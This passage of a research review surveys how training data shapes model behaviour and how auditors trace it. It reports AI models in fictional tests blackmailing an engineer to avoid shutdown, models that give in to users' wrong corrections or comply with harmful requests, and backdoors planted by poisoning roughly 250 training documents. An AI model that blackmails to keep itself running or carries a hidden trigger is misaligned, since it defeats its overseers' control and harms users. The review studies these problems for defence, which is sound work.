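*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a version of that test on small models. The models were trained on an artificial world in which every task has two variants, one standing for aligned behaviour and the other for misaligned behaviour. Raising the misaligned variant's share of pretraining from 32.5% to 100% made later misalignment on one hard task spread further to other tasks. The measure of spread, which adjusts for the effect on that task itself, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. So the pretraining mix can in principle affect how far misalignment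 spreads, but whether it does for natural language is an open question.

Developers have access to their own data, but they may also rely on indirect evidence. In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safety training had not covered such situations and that the models fell back on expectations from pretraining, most likely learned from science fiction. When the researchers trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

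None of these experiments removed science fiction from the pretraining data. In another experiment, training on 3 million tokens of advice to users about ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on a set of similar tests from 22% to about 1%. If very different texts can correct the behaviour, then the fact that one of them works is only weak evidence about what caused it. Anthropic does not publish its corpus, so outsiders can't search it for the stories or test the effect of removing them.

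### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested a related idea by changing the pretraining data itself. They wanted to know whether models behave badly partly because they have read so much about AIs that behave badly, an idea they call self-fulfilling misalignment. They compared the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model with three others of the same size:

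- For a filtered model, a word list removed most discussion of AI, which took out 9.3% of the pretraining documents and 7.9% of the midtraining documents.
- A second model trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AIs take misaligned actions.
- A third trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AIs consider such actions and behave well.

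Tice and colleagues measured misalignment by giving the models 4,174 scenarios with two options each. One option, such as avoiding shutdown, was misaligned but useful to an AI with its own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and a textbook on AI safety. The synthetic documents describe situations like those in the article questions, with nearly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. No documents are based on the textbook questions, so the textbook questions test whether the effect generalises.

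| Model | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

Under the earlier definition, the removed text's influence on misaligned choices is 31 − 45 = −14 points for the article questions and −18 points for the textbook questions. The test measured behaviour after actual retraining, and it shows that filtering by topic can change what a model chooses as well as what it knows. Each run took about 20,000 H100 hours, which would cost about $40,000 at $2 an hour.

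However, the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI along with the stories about evil machines, so the result can't show which of these mattered. The result also doesn't hold for every measure of behaviour. On a personality test, the filtered model scored worse than the unfiltered one on traits such as narcissism and psychopathy, and closer to chance. Tice and colleagues think it may have learned little about how an AI is supposed to behave. They have released the filtered corpora, so other researchers can examine what the filter did and try narrower versions.

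### How strong the evidence is

The evidence that discussion of AI causes misalignment is weaker than the evidence that it causes alignment, although the paper's title includes both claims. Choosing at random would give 50% misaligned answers, as would always picking the first option, because Tice and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options. The unfiltered model's 45% is therefore close to the score of a model with no preference. The model given misaligned documents reached only 51%, even after thousands of documents about each scenario. The added documents had no effect on answers to the textbook questions.

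The aligned documents had a much larger effect, which also held for the textbook questions. But a commenter on a post about an earlier version of the work, also titled *Alignment Pretraining*, suspected that much of the effect came from how closely the documents resembled the test questions. Tice and colleagues had also tried fictional stories about good AIs, which worked far less well. In their reply, they attributed this to the stories containing much less information per page about how an AI should behave. Both explanations fit the results, and the textbook questions don't fully decide between them because they have the same format and machine author.

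Other commenters worried about side effects of filtering. For example, a model that has never read about AIs cheating on their training tasks may not know that developers object to it. Tice and colleagues don't recommend filtering either, and they found that adding aligned documents worked better. They trained only one model per condition, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

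The effect also depends on when in training the model sees the documents. In the earlier version, the misaligned documents appeared only in midtraining, and the model was still more misaligned than the unfiltered one after post-training (60% against 46%). In the later version, they appeared throughout pretraining, and after post-training the model was less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. If so, an auditor who found a lot of text about malicious AI in a corpus could not tell from that alone whether it had made the finished model worse.

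The aligned documents had a more consistent effect. After identical post-training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Adding the documents only in the last billion tokens of training worked nearly as well as adding them from the start. A test of that length would take less than 40 processor-hours, so an auditor could compare many kinds of text this way. However, adding text measures something different from removing it.

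The treatment did not prevent emergent misalignment. Kyle O'Brien, who worked on both this study and Deep Ignorance, reports that models trained on the aligned documents still became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky advice. He thinks self-fulfilling misalignment is real but is unsure whether it is the most important risk.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 aligned documents, another on 230,000 misaligned ones and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. The copies ranked in the expected order on the multiple-choice questions, but the differences were smaller than in the original study.

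The differences disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversations, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents behaved about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. When the copies acted as agents, their three average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on either kind of document may help a model recognise misalignment, and notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few. An auditor who used only the multiple-choice questions would have expected the misaligned documents to make the model more dangerous in use, but they did not do so in these tests.

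## Harmful compliance in Olmo traced to post-training data

An auditor who has only a model's pretraining data can end up searching the wrong text. At one point in its post-training, OLMo 2 7B refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. One stage later, it still refused the request on its own but complied in 95% of attempts when the request ended with a 50-word limit.

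Both versions of the model had the same pretraining, so it can't explain the difference between them. Web text presumably taught the model how to write a false rumour, and OLMoTrace might well find similar rumours in that text. But the model began to write them on request during a later stage that used about 378,000 examples, a tiny fraction of its training text.

Researchers could locate the change because Ai2 publishes a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, compares the checkpoints from before and after the change and traces it to particular training examples. The paper is from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

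### Training on pairs of answers

The stage that introduced the behaviour was preference training. It comes after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. Each preference example consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected. Ai2 used a method called direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the SFT model:

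margin = log [p(accepted) / p₀(accepted)] − log [p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)]

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

Here p is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, p₀ is the probability that the frozen copy assigns to the same answer, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the margin rises.

DPO's margin depends only on how the accepted answer's probability changes relative to the rejected answer's. Doubling the accepted answer's probability and halving the rejected answer's gives a margin of log 4, as does halving the accepted answer's and cutting the rejected answer's to an eighth. DPO can therefore teach a model anything that tends to distinguish accepted answers from rejected ones, whether or not the developers intended it.

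To make the pairs for OLMo 2, Ai2 had several models from a pool of 20 answer each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The highest-graded answer became the accepted one, and a random one of the others became the rejected one.

Xiao and Aranguri noticed the pattern in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. They took 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions from this collection, sampled 100 answers to each from both checkpoints, and had GPT-5-mini score the answers. The rate of harmful answers rose sharply after DPO, but only when the prompt included the formatting instruction. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

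### From a change in behaviour to a list of examples

Goodfire traced the change with a probe, which here is a direction in the model's internal activations. The method has five steps:

1. Collect clear cases of the new behaviour. Grok 4 wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and the researchers added formatting instructions to them. They kept the 150 requests that produced harmful answers only from the DPO checkpoint and only with the instruction.
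2. Feed both checkpoints' answers to each request through the SFT model, and average its activations over each answer. Subtract the average for the SFT answer from the average for the DPO answer. The mean of these 150 differences is the probe.
3. Do the same for each of the 378,000 training pairs, subtracting the rejected answer's average from the accepted answer's.
4. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between their difference and the probe. This is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
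5. Remove or change the top-ranked pairs, and repeat DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

Suppose activations had only two entries and the probe was (3, 4). A pair with a difference of (6, 8) would score 1, or −1 if its two answers were swapped. A pair whose accepted answer is merely longer might have a difference of (4, −3), which scores 0. The sign is useful because it separates pairs that reward compliance from pairs on the same subject that reward refusal. Jiao and colleagues had found that gradient methods confuse unsafe conversations with refusals.

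The top-ranked pairs contained requests for crude or sexually explicit comic writing about real or fictional people, often with detailed instructions on tone and format. The accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused. An auditor looking for the source of compliance with disinformation requests might not have thought to check these pairs.

Xiao and Aranguri also checked that the probe captures the behaviour by adding it to the SFT model's activations. The model then complied with many more harmful requests that had formatting instructions, but hardly any more of those without such instructions.

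### What changed after retraining

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers | Side effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | The same, and a small drop in mathematics |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four models | 84% | No significant drop in mathematics |

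The first row is the best evidence about the source because it measures the effect of retraining without some of the data. Removing 8% of the pairs reduced the behaviour by well over half, far more than removing random pairs did. The probe also did better than a gradient method adapted from LESS and a ranking by GPT-5-mini, which scored how much more toxic each accepted answer was than the rejected one. But both alternatives did better than the probe at the smallest number of removals tested, so the probe may not be the best way to pick out a few of the worst examples.

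Swapping the answers in a pair trains the model to refuse, so it tests more than the effect of removing the pair. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to select 2.5% of the instruction data for four models, including two versions of OLMo 2, and tried to change how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting their answers had a strong effect, larger than that of rewriting random examples. So rewriting examples can change a behaviour even if the original examples did little to cause it.

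The 84% reduction required removing much more data. If the 20 models contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs, or roughly 140,000, would include an answer from at least one of any given four models. Each ranking method also picked a different set of four models, so the result doesn't identify the responsible models with much confidence.

Goodfire reports these costs for ranking the whole dataset:

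| Method | Computation | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | 12 H100-hours | about $30 |
| Gradient method | 128 H100-hours | about $320 |
| LLM judge (GPT-5-mini) | Paid service | $500 |

The cost figure for the probe excludes the work of building it. To find the 150 requests, Xiao and Aranguri generated 100 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without the formatting instruction, from two checkpoints. GPT-5-mini then scored all 3.2 million answers. The judge scored about 756,000 answers in the training data for $500, so at the same price per answer, this step would have cost about $2,100. The gradient method used the same 150 requests, but the LLM judge didn't need them. The judge may therefore be cheaper overall for a single behaviour that an auditor can easily describe. The probe has the advantage when an auditor already has examples of the behaviour or wants to trace several behaviours,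 because the activations for the training pairs can be stored and reused. *Concept Influence* also supports using cheaper methods, since its efficient approximations performed about as well as influence functions in many settings.

### Predicting the change before training

In June 2026, Goodfire tried to predict what a model would learn from a preference dataset before anyone trained on it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, and Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* presents it to potential customers. Goodfire is building the method into Silico, its platform for model developers, so the company has a commercial interest in the results.

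The main test data was Dolci, the roughly 260,000 preference pairs behind Olmo 3. Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to record which features are active in the accepted and rejected answers of each pair. A feature counts as +1 if it is active only in the accepted answer, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. They sorted the pairs into groups by the content of both answers, without regard to which one was accepted. For each group of pairs and each set of related features, they then computed:

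preference signal = average score inside the group − average score in the other pairs

The subtraction removes effects common to the whole dataset. For example, accepted answers might be longer in general and so contain more features of every kind.

To test the predictions, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on Olmo 3's post-training data and compared its answers before and after DPO. Predictions for sets of features across the dataset had an R² of 0.9, so they explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes. For changes specific to one kind of prompt, R² was 0.58. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so these figures may not hold for unfamiliar prompts. Many of the dataset-wide features also concern formatting, tone and stock refusal phrases. The 0.58 figure is probably a better guide to rare, dangerous behaviours, since the relevant groups often make up only about 0.1% of the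 data.

The method revealed a safety problem. In some groups of pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request, often one presented as fiction, while the rejected answer refused. As this would suggest, DPO reduced refusals of harmful requests in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including two versions of Olmo 3. For the largest model, Goodfire used an older Ai2 dataset. Ai2 (2026) acknowledges the problem and says that Goodfire traced part of it to individual pairs. It says the published pairs, checkpoints, training recipes and tests made this possible.

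*Where do LLM values come from*, a study from the MATS research training programme, found a similar pattern when it tested Olmo 3 7B at each stage on nearly 44,000 questions that each involve a choice between two values. The model became safer during SFT and less safe during DPO, and changed little during reinforcement learning.

Finding the responsible pairs did not always lead to a fix. For harmful requests, the most consistent remedy was reward shaping, which leaves the data alone and corrects the training signal:

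corrected reward = original reward − λ × score for the unwanted concept

Increasing λ strengthens the correction, so developers can raise refusal above its level before DPO, which removing data can't reliably do. Bhalla and colleagues also tried to correct four narrower behaviours, including answering nonsensical physics questions with flattery and inventing web links on sensitive subjects. All four became less common on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable.

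Searching only one training stage can miss the source of a behavior, as one of the failures suggests. Bhalla and colleagues removed preference pairs that rewarded a questionable kind of fan fiction, yet DPO still made the model more likely to write it. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. The model had probably learned the habit during SFT, and other preference pairs about fan fiction may have strengthened it.

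### Bad lessons from harmless-looking pairs

A ranking always puts some example first, even if no small set of examples caused the behaviour. *Where do LLM values come from* gives the example of Olmo 3, which learned during DPO to affirm a user's psychotic beliefs. Goodfire's probe method ranked a pair that rewards compliance highest and a pair that rewards refusal lowest. The ranking didn't explain why the first kind of pair had more influence than the second. OLMo 2's data had the same mixture of pairs, and its most negative score (−0.63) was slightly further from zero than its most positive one (0.59).

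In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced a behaviour to the preference stage (DPO) but could not trace it to particular preference pairs. They asked Olmo 3 7B factual questions that it could answer correctly, then told it that it was wrong. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

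The data contains no obvious examples of this. Only 4% of the pairs involve more than one exchange. The user corrects a fact in just 11 of those, and none of the 11 show the assistant abandoning a correct answer. When Blank and colleagues used Goodfire's method to remove up to 60,000 pairs, almost a quarter of the dataset, the behaviour barely changed.

The cause was the choice of models that wrote the answers. For about 125,000 pairs, Ai2 had accepted every answer from Qwen3 32B and rejected every answer from the smaller Qwen3 0.6B. (GPT-4.1 had helped select most of the other pairs, and Ettinger and colleagues found that the two kinds of pairs improved different abilities.) The larger Qwen model is 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give in when a user challenges a correct answer. Training on these pairs alone raised the rate to 35%, while swapping the accepted and rejected answers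 lowered it to 0.6%.

Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models, each on answers from a different pair of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the pair's harmful compliance rates predicted the trained model's rate with an R² of 0.76. Through DPO, the trained models seem to have learned a difference between the paired models that isn't visible in any single answer. An auditor reading the answer pairs one by one would have found nothing wrong, but could have found the source with a record of which model wrote each answer.

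### A filtering experiment that mostly failed

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee describe trying to filter behaviours out of Olmo 3's SFT data. They started from the midtrained 7-billion-parameter model and studied seven behaviours that became more common after SFT. These included bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked the training examples with an LLM judge, a probe, a method based on Goodfire's, and EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues' gradient method.

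Removing the top 10% or 25% of the examples rarely reduced a behaviour more than removing the same number at random. Refusal was the only clear exception. The probe also seemed to work for references to ethical frameworks, but that training run had largely failed to turn the model into an assistant. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contain both "valid" and a word such as "feeling", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Deleting every bold marker from the training examples didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text either.

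Rosser and Lee then trained the model only on coding problems. All the behaviours except refusal became more common, though bold formatting and validating feelings increased less than they did after ordinary SFT. When they added the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked in the top 25% for refusal, refusal came back, which is good evidence that those examples teach it.

### The control experiment

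A failed filter could mean that the attribution methods don't work. To check this, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture causes emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour to unrelated subjects. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how often the model gave misaligned answers.

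| Method | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation method based on Goodfire's | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Removal by known source | 100% | 0.0% |

The LLM judge did best. EK-FAC beat random removal by only 1.8 points, a difference that chance could easily explain with 800 answers per model. The task suits a judge well because risky financial advice is easy to tell from ordinary conversation by reading it.

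Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested gradients on a harder problem, ranking examples that were all bad. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers were misaligned. They then removed different fifths of the examples, using 12 training runs per condition. Removing the fifth with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random fifth, or the fifth that the WildGuard classifier rated most harmful, barely changed the rate.

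Their method may have worked better partly because its query contrasted aligned answers with misaligned ones, which cancels out what the two have in common. Scores computed with Qwen or Llama models were generally less effective for filtering Olmo's data than Olmo's own scores, so an auditor can't assume that another model's ranking will work as well.

The same study found that training on just 5% of the bad advice, about 295 examples, produced roughly the full rate of misalignment. This exposes a weakness in Rosser and Lee's control, in which they removed half of all the data, compared with only 10% or 25% in the main experiment. Removing 10% of the control mixture would have left at least 4,800 bad examples, and the model would probably have stayed misaligned however good the ranking was. The control therefore shows that some of the methods can find bad examples, but not that removing 10%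 or 25% of the data is enough to eliminate a behaviour those examples cause.

### Why filtering worked in one study and not the other

Both studies found that removing training data can change whether a model refuses requests. Goodfire reduced harmful compliance by removing preference pairs that rewarded it, and Rosser and Lee reduced refusal by removing SFT examples that taught it. Their findings differ only on whether this approach also works for broader behaviors.

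Rosser and Lee think that most of the broad habits already existed in the midtrained model, as part of one or more assistant-like characters, and that SFT mainly made the model adopt such a character more consistently. If so, almost any assistant data, even coding problems, would bring out the habits, and no particular examples would be responsible for them. To test this, they started the midtrained model's reasoning with the word "Okay", which made it behave more like an assistant without any training. For most of the habits, either this or excluding the midtrained model's unusable answers closed the whole gap with the SFT model. A gap remained for bold formatting, validating feelings and refusal.

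This explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. SFT seems to have taught the model to validate feelings, yet filtering the SFT data did not remove the behaviour. During DPO, Olmo 3 also became much more likely to give in to users, and filtering the preference pairs hardly helped. Filtering a stage's data can work only if that stage taught the behaviour, and did so mainly through examples that a method can identify. An auditor can check the first condition with little compute by testing the checkpoints from before and after the stage, but the second is hard to establish without retraining.

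The studies also differ in scale. Goodfire repeated DPO on the full preference dataset. To save computation, Rosser and Lee trained only a small set of added weights on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the SFT data. Their model gave usable answers as an assistant 49% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the midtrained model and 98% for the published one. Such light training may bring out existing behaviors but teach few new ones, so filtering could work better on the full SFT stage.

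To trace habits the midtrained model already had, an auditor would have to search earlier data. Olmo 3's midtraining text includes Tulu 3, an instruction dataset that Ai2 later reused for SFT, so removing examples only from the SFT data can leave similar ones in place. Rosser and Lee repeated part of their experiment on a checkpoint from before midtraining. That checkpoint needed four times as much training to become a coherent assistant, but filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for the habit of validating feelings.

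## Planted documents and hidden traits: sources that are hard to see

Most of the sources in the previous sections consisted of thousands or millions of documents, but a few hundred planted documents can be enough to give a model a secret behaviour. A model can also pick up a trait from text that shows no sign of it.

### How few documents can plant a behaviour

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its prompt contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Someone who can get text into the training data can plant a backdoor through what is called data poisoning. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model.

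In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the share of planted documents in the training text hardly matters. The researchers, mostly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents scattered at random through the training text. They trained all four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models.

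A hundred planted documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training total, whereas a 0.1% share would have been 260 million tokens.

The planted behaviour was very simple. The model wrote gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it in a base model. They got similar results with a backdoor that made Pythia switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely reduced the backdoor's success rate.

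More complicated behaviours may need more documents. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training. Olmo 3 7B was also trained on about 840 tokens per parameter, compared with at most 40 for the models in the main experiment. The figure of 250 documents is therefore plausible but untested for a model like Olmo 3.

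### Looking for 250 documents in a billion

Suppose someone had planted 250 documents among the 1.26 billion unique documents of Olmo 3's corpus. That is one in five million. If an auditor took a random sample of 0.45%, the share that Matlin and colleagues scored for their map, then:

expected number of planted documents in the sample = 250 × 0.0045 ≈ 1.1

chance that the sample contains none = (1 − 0.0045)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.32

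With a uniform sample, the auditor would miss all of the planted documents about a third of the time. Matlin and colleagues instead sampled up to 10,000 documents from each category. If the planted documents were all in the largest category, which has 44 million documents, the sample would contain an average of only 0.06 of them.

A larger sample would not help much. With 1.2% of the corpus, or about 15 million documents, the auditor would have a 95% chance of including at least one planted document, but would still have to recognise it. As with duplicates, removing one would presumably achieve nothing, because the other 249 would still plant the backdoor. In the experiment, 100 planted documents did not produce the backdoor, so the auditor would have to find and remove 150 to get down to that number.

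An auditor who knew the trigger could find every planted document in the main experiment within seconds by searching the whole corpus for it, because all of them contained it. An auditor who had seen the behaviour but only suspected what set it off could score the documents by their influence on the strange output. The model behaves normally in ordinary tests, so an auditor without either clue would have no trigger or output to trace. They could look for strange text instead, which might work for documents full of gibberish, but a different behaviour might need only ordinary-looking text.

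### Planting data to test the methods

Researchers can also plant harmless data to test attribution methods. They don't know the true source of most abilities, so they can't check whether a method has found it. But if they add text about an invented person and the model then answers questions about her, the added text must be the source, and a good method should rank it first. Quirke and colleagues did this on a small scale by fine-tuning a model on facts about 250 invented people.

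Apertus offers such a test in a full pretraining corpus. Hernández-Cano and colleagues inserted passages from public-domain books, each a set number of times up to 128, to measure memorisation, and they published the passages. An auditor could use them to check whether a method finds every copy and how its scores change with the number of copies. Since Apertus rarely reproduces passages verbatim, the auditor would have to trace the probability that the model assigns to them.

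Adding test data to a large model's corpus normally requires the developer's cooperation or a lot of money. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, reduced the cost by running ten experiments inside one training run. They retrained OLMo 2 1B, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens and changed 1.8% of the data. They compared the result with Ai2's original model, which was trained in nearly the same way without the changes. At the speed of the Deep Ignorance runs, the training run would take roughly 1,300 processor-hours, or $2,600.

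When Bordt and Pawelczyk put benchmark questions and their answers into the training text, the model's score on those questions rose by about one percentage point if each appeared four times and by 19 points if each appeared 144 times. An auditor who finds a few copies of WMDP-Bio questions in a corpus could use figures like these to judge how much the copies inflated the model's score. In another experiment, the model completed 74.4% of a set of passages word for word, although none of them occurred verbatim in its training data. An exact search of the corpus would have found no full match for these passages, even though the model had learned them from it.

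Running the experiments together could have distorted the results, for example if planted mathematics problems had affected what the model learned from planted facts. Bordt and Pawelczyk checked for this by training existing checkpoints further on the experimental data, and found negligible interactions between the experiments. They also reproduced five findings that other researchers had obtained from separate runs. Their software works with Olmo 3, so other groups can plant their own test data.

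A method that fails on planted data is unlikely to do better in a real audit. Success on planted data is less informative, because an invented fact has one known source and a real fact usually has many.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train a new model, the student, on text written by an existing one, the teacher. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can inherit its teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment, in which researchers tell a teacher to be obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes names cats as its favourite animal.

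Anthropic reports that the effect also occurs with code and written reasoning, and that misalignment can pass to a student in the same way. Neither people nor language models could find the trait by reading the data. The transfer generally fails if the teacher and student started from different base models, so the numbers probably contain small regularities that affect only a model with nearly the same weights. The effect may also depend on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

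An experiment without a teacher shows how unreadable such a source can be. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on nearly 20,000 lists of random numbers and used gradients to estimate how much each number pushed the model towards naming a certain animal as its favourite. Then they started again from the original model and trained it on the same lists, but skipped 27% of the numbers.

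| Numbers skipped in training | Answers that name the elephant |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 17% |
| Random choice | 18–21% |
| Those that most favoured the elephant | close to 0% |
| Those that most opposed the elephant | 80% |

Retraining confirmed that the influence scores had identified data that mattered, but someone who looked at the numbers in that data would learn nothing from them. The effect was also spread across the data. When Long and Paulo left out one tenth of the ranking at a time, the elephant's share rose steadily from 1% when leaving out the most favourable tenth to 50% when leaving out the least favourable. The numbers that mattered differed between models, and even between runs of the same model with a different seed and data order, so an auditor would need to reproduce the particular training run. These are preliminary results on a small model, and a one-word answer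 about animals is easier to shift than most behaviour.

### Traits inherited from ordinary answers

Models can also inherit traits through realistic training data. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, from June 2026, investigated why Gemini 3 Flash sometimes blackmails someone in a contrived test scenario and sometimes doubts that the year is 2026. The researchers trained Flash's base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. Both traits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but neither appeared with Olmo's original answers, so the traits came from the answers rather than the prompts.

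The researchers then narrowed the cause of each trait to a small group of prompts. For blackmail, these were the 540 prompts where an answer involved role-play. For confusion about the date, they were the 734 where an answer mentioned a date. Replacing only Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect.

Arthur Conmy repeated the experiment with openly available models in *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026). The teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails almost every time, and the student was an Nvidia Nemotron model. Of the 20,000 training prompts, 844 involved role-play.

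| Training of the student | Blackmail rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4.7% |
| All of the teacher's answers | 25.8% |
| Role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Role-play answers rewritten by a model that rarely blackmails | 8.7% |

The role-play examples have no influence by the definition used so far, because the student behaves the same without them. Yet replacing them cuts the rate by two-thirds. Google DeepMind's explanation is that attribution by removal suits behaviours that depend on a few examples. When any large enough part of the data teaches the behaviour, the examples left after removal still teach it.

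Conmy also trained Llama 3.2 3B on answers from Qwen 3.5 9B, which often repeats Chinese state positions on sensitive subjects. A classifier flagged only 4 of the 20,000 answers as related to these subjects. After Conmy removed those 4, Llama trained on the rest still denied about 35% of the documented facts in a test, compared with 1% before training. Adding 660 honest answers on the sensitive subjects lowered the rate to about 5%.

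The teachers and students in these experiments came from different base models, so subliminal learning probably doesn't explain the traits. They may instead come from mild signs that the filters missed, such as the way a model writes about politics in general. An auditor who knew which model wrote the answers could find the likely source by testing that model for the trait, as with the sycophancy that Olmo 3 learned from Qwen's answers.

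### GhostBusters

If an inherited trait leaves no obvious sign in the data, an auditor first has to find out what the trait is. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 26, 2026) attempts this on data from *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026). *Phantom Transfer* showed that a teacher model's liking for a person, country or religion can pass to student models from other families through ordinary answers, and that it survived all 11 data-level defences tested.

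The data suits an experiment because the hidden trait is known and the same teacher also wrote answers without it. Rosser and colleagues report that their method, GradDiff, identifies the trait without a prior description of it. According to Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the work, GradDiff labelled the four datasets as British spelling, devotional language, American politics and Soviet history. The hidden favourites were, in the same order, the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan and Stalin.

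The labels point to the right subjects, but they also suggest that the traits were not fully hidden. A filter that removes every mention of the United Kingdom can leave British spelling in place. Conmy raises a similar doubt about the original study, citing signs that its filters may have missed indirect associations such as London's rain.

Rosser and colleagues also looked for the responsible answers. They replaced 1% of the data with clean answers to the same prompts and retrained the model. Barlark gives these rates at which the model then named the favourite:

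| How they chose the answers to replace | Rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing replaced | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| LLM judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic, a new method | 31% |

An LLM judge did best in Rosser and Lee's control experiment, but here it did only slightly better than chance, while MAGIC removed about two-fifths of the effect. This is the clearest case so far in which influence scores seem worth computing. The same scores can also help someone plant a trait.

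An auditor would rarely have a clean counterpart for every suspicious answer. According to the summary, Rosser and colleagues consider the task unusually favourable, their methods were slow and expensive, and their first attempts in more realistic settings failed.

### What an open corpus adds

Some harmful data has an effect only in combination with other data. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on examples of cheating on coding tasks, each with a prompt that encouraged the cheating. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, as it had before training. When clean examples with an ordinary prompt made up 80% of the mixture, the rate under the encouraging prompt rose to 16%. They attribute this to the clean examples teaching the model to connect the bad behaviour with the encouraging prompt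 instead of with the task. An auditor who tested only the cheating examples would have found them harmless, but one with the complete training data could test the combination.

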